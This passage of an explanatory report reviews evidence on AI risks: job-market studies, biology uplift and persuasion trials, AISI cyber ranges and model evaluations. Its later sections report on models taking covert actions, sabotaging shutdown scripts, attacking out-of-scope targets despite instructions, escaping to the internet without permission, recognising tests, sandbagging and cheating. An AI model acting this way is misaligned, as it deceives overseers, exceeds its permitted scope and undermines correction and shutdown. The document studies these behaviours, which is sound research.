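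METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. In late October 2026, agents belonging to Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI knew whose test it was, but its published account named no models or developers because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. Like Hugging Face, it could describe what the agents did but relied on others to identify the models behind them.

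### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

Some harms never produce an incident. A graduate who applies for 60 jobs and hears nothing back cannot know whether employers have given the junior work to AI. In the AI Incident Database's roundup for May to July 2026, only five of the 148 incident IDs concern economic harms, such as disputes over layoffs, price-setting and software that scores job applicants.

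Economists look for these effects in employment statistics instead. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment among 22–25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had not suffered a similar decline. The title of their August 2026 update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, but the update found that employment among the young workers was 19% below that of their peers.

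The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed group with employment among its peers; it is not the share of young workers who lost a job. If employment had grown by 10% among the peers and fallen by 11% in the exposed group, the gap would be about 19%. Part of the gap can also come from companies hiring fewer people, without dismissing anyone.

It is harder to tell whether AI caused this gap between young and older workers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when American interest rates were rising quickly and technology companies were starting to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Software developers were exposed to all of this at once. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen control for shocks that affect a whole company, and they still find the pattern when they leave out computing jobs. But a company that needs to save money often stops hiring juniors long before it dismisses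 experienced staff, which would produce a similar gap even without AI.

"Exposure" estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do, but an employer in an exposed field may not be using AI at all. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) measured use directly by surveying 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linking their answers to official records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect of AI use on either, and its estimates ruled out average effects of more than about 1%.

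Both findings may be right. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI tools were less capable, and an average across all workers can hide a large effect on the few who are just starting out. Comparing junior hiring at companies that adopted AI with junior hiring at similar companies that did not would help, but the adopters might have been planning to cut junior jobs anyway.

### What observation misses

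This kind of evidence is weakest for rare catastrophes. Suppose three years pass without an AI-assisted biological attack. If the probability of an attack is *p* each year, independent of other years, the chance of three years without one is (1 − *p*)³, which is above 5% for any *p* up to about 63%. By the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, three years without an attack therefore cannot rule out even a 60% chance of one each year. Ruling out a yearly probability above 1% would take about 300 years without an attack.

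The calculation also overstates how much a lack of incidents tells us, because it assumes that *p* stays the same. A lack of incidents in 2023 is weak evidence about 2026 if models have since gained the abilities an attacker would need. If a risk depends on capabilities that no model has yet, there are no incidents to observe, so assessors have to rely on experiments, tests and forecasts.

Slow harms are hard to demonstrate for a different reason. To show that AI is weakening people's ability to think for themselves, researchers need to compare users with similar people who don't use it, or with records of the same users from before they started. Researchers can't collect those records later, so they need to test schoolchildren before chatbots become part of their homework. Comparing users with non-users also gets harder every year, as non-users become fewer and less typical.

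Near misses can provide some of the evidence that is missing because disasters are rare, as they do in aviation, but AI companies hold most of the records. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this at around that time. If the agents had not interfered with Hugging Face in July, people outside the company might never have learned about the earlier access.

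## Evidence from experiments on people

Researchers can study a harm before it happens by giving some people access to AI, withholding it from others and comparing how well the two groups do a task that an attacker would need to carry out. Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had. In biology, the usual comparison is with people who have only the internet.

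Comparing people with and without AI matters because much dangerous knowledge is already public, and a chatbot adds little if it only repeats a textbook that anyone can borrow. Marginal risk is the extra risk that AI adds to what people could do without it. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempted some crime, and AI raised their chance of success from 1% to 1.4%. Successful crimes would rise from 10 to 14 a year, so the marginal risk would be four crimes a year. An uplift study can estimate the change in the success rate but not the number of people who will attempt the crime, which might grow if AI made it look easier.

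In a randomised trial, researchers assign AI to some participants at random. If people chose whether to use it, the most able or determined might choose it, and they would probably have done better anyway. With random assignment and enough participants, the two groups will be similar in skill, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. Economists who study young workers have to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates and the end of a hiring boom, but in a trial such influences affect both groups alike.

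A well-run trial is the strongest evidence available about a harm that has not yet happened. It shows cause and effect, and it measures what people achieve with AI, which may be much less than experts could achieve with it.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on what it calls the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used low-risk substitutes for dangerous materials.

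All participants first had four hours of training in how to use language models. A computer program then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but only the AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

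The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. Anyone who dropped out counted as not having finished. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

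The other results are a little more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It passed the threshold among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this is weaker evidence because attendance was not random. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step.

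After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it might have reduced success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it. Under the model, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least somewhat. However, an attacker would have to complete a series of tasks, and for the three core tasks together the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

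### How many people the trial needed

Only nine people completed the core tasks in the experiment by Hong and colleagues, too few to conclude that AI failed to help novices. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so even doubling that rate would add only 6.6 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily hide.

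A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. For the usual two-sided test at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, z₂ is 0.84. The following arithmetic, which does not come from the paper, applies the formula to a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

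n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317

The trial would have needed about 317 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is a test only for improvement, and the same formula then gives about 250. They calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had had that effect, the trial would have missed it nearly two times out of three.

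The trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, so its null result is better evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one. It does not show that uplift is absent.

A trial with 317 people in each group would take almost 100,000 hours of participants' time if it ran for as many sessions. Researchers would need fewer people if the tasks were easier. For example, if 30% of the internet group succeeded, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of the success rate. But easier tasks provide less evidence about whether a novice could do something as hard as making a weapon.

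### Much larger gains on a screen

Novices seem to benefit far more from AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

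Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one set of problems as the most extreme case, so the overall figure of 4.16 may be a ratio of odds rather than of scores, which would make the gain sound larger than it was. The groups were also small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written problems, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds did the programming tasks.

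Still, the contrast with the laboratory is large, and the participants' behaviour suggests two reasons. First, laboratory work may depend on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Second, novices may not use AI as effectively as they could. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In the laboratory, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Users became less confident over the weeks that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

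If inexperience limits what novices gain from AI, people with some training could gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that basic university-level biology may help users ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more experience benefited more from AI, but very few participants had much experience.

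Earlier trials also produced conflicting results. Bengio and colleagues describe several that found little or no effect. These trials had few participants and used models that soon became outdated. A more recent trial, by Anthropic, found substantial uplift on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. This result contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. These tasks, too, tested whether people could work out what to do but not whether they could carry it out.

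### Can AI out-persuade an expert?

Experiments on persuasion are much easier to run at scale, because a conversation takes minutes and needs no laboratory. In a February 2026 summary of the evidence, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experimental settings. In one experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda moved opinions by 21.2 percentage points and real covert propaganda by 23. In another, with 25,982 people, AI messages about policy moved opinions by nine points and human messages by eight.

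Their table lists seven experiments, but only three compare AI with people. The other four show that AI can change people's beliefs or behaviour but cannot show uplift. Even when experiments did compare AI with people, those people were often not experts, though a political campaign can hire experts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person.

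| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

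The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and whether the claims were true made little difference.

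This helps reconcile the experiments with Bengio and colleagues' summary. A short message from an AI may be about as persuasive as one from a skilled person, as the earlier research suggested, but an AI can fit far more information into a live conversation than a person can.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

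The effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effects of the AI and the canvassers on donations were also no longer detectable.

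How much AI adds in a real campaign depends on what it replaces. If it replaces a skilled debater, the table suggests a gain of about five points. But few campaigns can afford to have an expert talk to every voter for 15 minutes, and the canvassers in these experiments earned £140 an hour. For most voters the alternative may be no conversation at all, and then the gain is the AI's whole effect of about 13 points, at least for a while. However, the participants were paid to take part, while a campaign first has to get people to listen. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

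### Accepting an AI's mistakes

Experiments can also test harms that nobody intends, such as automation bias, in which people trust a machine too readily. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

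The finding about effort is easier to interpret than the one about attitudes, because researchers can decide at random who has to do extra work to correct a mistake, but they can't assign people an attitude. People who like AI may differ in other ways, such as being younger or in more of a hurry.

AI suggestions can also affect what people believe. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, 1,506 people wrote about social media with an AI that suggested text favouring one side. Their own opinions moved towards that side by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the AI was biased.

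Neither experiment shows that people lose the ability to think for themselves, because participants did one short task and the concern about human autonomy is over years of use. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% after several months of working with it. This is closer to the long-term harm, but the study was observational, so something other than AI use may have caused the drop.

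Randomising who gets an AI companion does not fully settle whether heavy use makes people lonelier, because researchers can give someone a chatbot more easily than they can make that person want to talk to it for hours. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised study over an extended period, measuring loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence on AI. Bengio and colleagues cite it among the studies that associate heavy use with greater loneliness. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have isolated them, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Another randomised study, by Guingrich and Graziano, found no measurable effect on social health or emotional dependence, and other researchers have found that chatbots can reduce loneliness.

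### Volunteers in place of attackers

The most informative experiment would be to ask people to build a biological weapon and see whether AI helped, but nobody can ethically run it. Researchers use harmless procedures instead, though Bengio and colleagues explain that publishing even these results may spread dangerous information or break national security laws. Hong and colleagues needed authorisation from an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts to publish their trial.

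The substitutes make the results uncertain in both directions. Hong and colleagues made success easier by providing a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also made it easier by letting participants treat the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But participants were not allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. A determined group could take years and recruit a trained biologist. The trial provides little evidence about such a group, for which AI might be either unnecessary or much more useful.

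Ethics also limits who can take part. The people most at risk from an AI companion may be teenagers in distress, and no responsible researcher would randomly assign them to a product that might make them worse. A trial with healthy adults could find no average effect even if the product seriously harmed a few vulnerable people. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues tested arguments about government policy and appeals for a children's charity, so they did not measure how well an AI could recruit someone into a violent movement or persuade a pensioner to hand over her savings.

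The available models changed during the laboratory trial. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. In the 2026 Report, published the same month, Bengio and colleagues could say only that the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, had helped fund an uplift study that had not yet reported results. That study was probably this trial, since the Forum was among its funders.

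Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. Later models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences, and novices may get better at using AI. But better advice would not necessarily improve anyone's manual skill, so the size of any change in the results is hard to predict without another trial.

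## Evidence from tests of models

Testing models is much quicker than running a trial on people. Evaluators can give each new model the same tasks, repeat them as often as their budget allows and compare the results within days. Many of these tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do. Others measure what a model tends to do when several responses are possible, such as whether it reports that it has failed at a task. Assessments of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control rely heavily on both kinds of test, though neither measures harm directly.

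### From a task to a claim about risk

Evaluators who want to know whether a new model makes company networks less safe need six steps to get from a test to an answer, and each step can go wrong.

| Step | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: describe who might cause harm, and how | A criminal with little skill uses an AI agent to take over a company's network | The real danger comes from someone else, such as skilled hackers who now work faster |
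| Proxy task: choose a safe task that resembles the harmful one | The model attacks a simulated network | The simulation lacks something that would stop a real attacker |
| Elicitation: draw out the model's best performance | Evaluators switch off safety filters and provide tools and plenty of computing power | They provide too little, and underestimate the model |
| Score: measure the result | Evaluators count successful attempts | There are too few attempts, or the model cheats |
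| Threshold: decide which score calls for action | Beyond a set level, the developer adds safeguards | The level has little to do with real danger |
| Inference: argue from the score to the risk | Attacks on companies will become more common | The argument ignores how many people want to attack and how well companies defend themselves |

A simulation without defenders makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while a small computing budget makes it look less dangerous. Success is also stronger evidence than failure. If a model takes over the simulated network without cheating, it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have stopped too soon.

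### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its early cyber tests included "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic to evaluate advanced systems, and that they represent defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to combine many steps.

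One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have had more success.

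In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier version's rate. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. Better evidence of improvement came from another range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before and which the newer version solved in 3 of 10 attempts.

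A failure on Cooling Tower can also be easy to misread. The range tests attacks on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The earlier version of the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failure does not show that it was bad at attacking operational technology.

Neither range had active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Tests on a range without defenders can show that a model has the technical skill to get from one end of a network to the other, but not whether anyone would catch it.

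AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no route deliberately planted for attackers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

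Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI had also intended the models to break into the network's external machines before they could reach protected internal systems, but a configuration mistake let them skip that step.

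AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, because they might do even better in the same network with better tools. But they could do worse against a real company with people monitoring its alarms, because the test had no defenders and the configuration mistake also made the task easier.

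Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre did try to infer real-world risk from the test score. According to Help Net Security, he thought the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help. He based this partly on the security practices his agency commonly encounters, which tests of models don't measure. Most British company networks probably have weaker protections than Zero Energy.

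### What "cannot rule out" means

In 2025, several AI companies released models with additional safeguards against biological misuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies' tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a much weaker claim than a finding that the models would help.

Suppose a company will not accept a model that doubles a novice's chance of success. It runs a trial to estimate how many times as likely success is with AI as without it. A 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.5 would rule out a doubling, and one from 2.3 to 4 would show that the model more than doubles the chance. In Hong and colleagues' trial on novices, the interval for a typical laboratory task was 0.74 to 2.62, which is too wide to show whether AI doubles the chance of success.

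Evaluators need evidence to show that a danger exists, but they can fail to rule one out just because their test was poor. For example, a trial with five people in each group would almost never rule out a doubling, even if the model were useless.

A developer can add safeguards only when tests show danger, or add them unless tests rule danger out. When test results are uncertain, only the second standard leads to extra safeguards. Anthropic used this more cautious standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for stricter safeguards, but could no longer clearly rule this out. OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT Agent two months later, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

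Question-and-answer tests are an easy way to rule out danger while models are weak. A model that provides less biological knowledge than a textbook is unlikely to help a novice much. But the tests no longer provide this reassurance once a model does well. On AISI's questions, human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Frontier models have since far surpassed the experts in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. AISI also tests whether models can write laboratory procedures and troubleshoot experiments, because knowledge alone does not make a model as useful as an experienced researcher.

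A high score on such questions therefore removes a reason to think the model is safe but does not show that it is dangerous. If more companies announce that they cannot rule out a danger, their models may have become more dangerous, or their tests may have become too easy. If the companies rely on similar tests, several such announcements are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Deception and shutdown in the laboratory

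To assess the risk of loss of control, evaluators need to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Many studies of these tendencies are about "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, measured a narrower behaviour called "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that they found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before it was trained to reason about rules against scheming, and in 0.4% afterwards. OpenAI said it had no evidence that models already in use could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming.

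In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, tested whether models would avoid being switched off. It gave them simple problems to solve on a computer and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the script, even when their instructions explicitly told them not to interfere. In one version of the experiment, this happened in 97% of attempts.

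However, small changes in wording made a large difference. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that, in an early version of the experiment, the sabotage stopped when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. The models may have been trying to follow two conflicting instructions rather than to preserve themselves. When Palisade then tried clearer instructions with more models, the sabotage often decreased but did not always stop.

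*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises this field and compares it to research on ape language in the 1970s. Several teams then believed they had taught chimpanzees sign language, partly because of striking anecdotes about what the animals had signed. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim had largely been copying his trainers.

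Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They say researchers rely too much on anecdotes, even though one alarming transcript may be the strangest of thousands. Many studies lack control conditions, so nobody can tell whether a model would have done the same thing without the supposed motive. Researchers also describe models as wanting, knowing or intending things when a simpler explanation may fit. The paper recommends that research on scheming continue with more rigorous methods.

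Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result shows what the missing controls can reveal. But some studies hold up better. OpenAI and Apollo Research used 26 test setups with more than 180 environments, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, so their findings do not rest on a few transcripts. They define a covert action mostly by behaviour, although they still attribute an intention to the model by using the word "deliberate".

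AISI has also compared models under the same conditions, giving them a simulated security test and recording whether they attacked software outside its scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often models completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

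Unclear instructions may explain part of this result, but they cannot explain all of it. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission to attack, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval. AISI therefore rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed attacks on other targets.

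Researchers who defend this work can also argue that some dangers don't depend on why a model acts as it does. If an agent disables its off switch because it has misunderstood an instruction, its operators still cannot switch it off. But the right response depends on the cause. Clearer instructions may fix a misunderstanding, but they would do little about a system that was trying to avoid shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face show that unsanctioned behaviour can have victims outside the laboratory, but explaining a real break-in requires the same care as explaining a test result.

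### When a model recognises the test

Tests can make an AI model look safer than it is if the model behaves better when it is being tested. Models often write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the reasoning to check whether these remarks affected the models' actions. When they removed the remarks, the models took more covert actions, and when they added such remarks, the models took fewer. The training against scheming had also made models mention testing more often. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from models behaving well because they took the situation for a test.

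This is one cause of the evaluation gap, the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and what it does in the world. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured part of this gap for six models. The two OpenAI researchers compared agents' decisions in a test of whether they respect warnings with similar decisions in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

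All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually fear the opposite, that models will behave better in tests. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In the second case, they presumably took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose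 changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

The real cases matched the test only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, in December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reported that models with better scores also tended to respect warnings more often in real use. A test can thus help a developer choose between two models even if it gives a wrong estimate of how often either will misbehave.

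Evaluators can't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to every score, because the error depends on what a model thinks the test is for and differs between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. The experiment added a sentence telling two Anthropic models that they were in a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

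Models could also hide their capabilities, which evaluators call sandbagging. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says a model might do this on a person's instructions or of its own accord, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Sandbagging would make reassuring results from dangerous-capability tests even less informative. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers realise, because the easiest cases to count are those in which a model's output mentions being tested.

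More realistic tests would help, but they have to keep improving. OpenAI says more capable models are better at spotting made-up data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

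### When the tests run out

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person would need, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so a model with a horizon of 12 hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, or that it is reliable at such tasks. If b were 1, the same model would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about three hours.

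Evaluators can estimate h only if the model fails often enough on the longer tasks. If it passes nearly everything, many values of h fit the results almost equally well. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

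AISI had the same trouble with its own set of cyber tasks. Only six of the tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could calculate time horizons only because it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit in its cyber ranges. This keeps models comparable over time, but the results understate what the newest ones can do.

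METR published a new version of its chart in November 2026, with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

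METR also added tasks that require judgement and that a computer cannot check automatically. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The week-long horizon therefore applies to work with clear goals and checkable results, which is only part of most jobs.

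Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. This is a fair warning against treating a benchmark as a description of office work. But the company's data have a weakness too, because the success rate can stay flat while models improve if employees give harder tasks to better models.

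Harder tests take a long time to build and may soon become too easy. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the test. Evaluators can add defenders to the next version, as AISI plans to do with its ranges. Until then, the best models always pass, so evaluators can't use the test to tell which of them is better.

### Who can run the tests

Developers run most of the tests they use to decide how to release a model. They have the unreleased versions, the computing power and the means to switch off safeguards. They also set the thresholds. For example, OpenAI defined the "Critical" level of cyber capability and determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it. In this case outsiders could check the classification, and AISI's researchers thought their results supported it, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber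 test in just 5 hours* (2026).

Government institutes depend on the developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The access OpenAI provided helped CAISI find two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. They initially seemed useless to attackers, but CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

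*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private company Irregular, reports results on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, a less artificial test than a simulated network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

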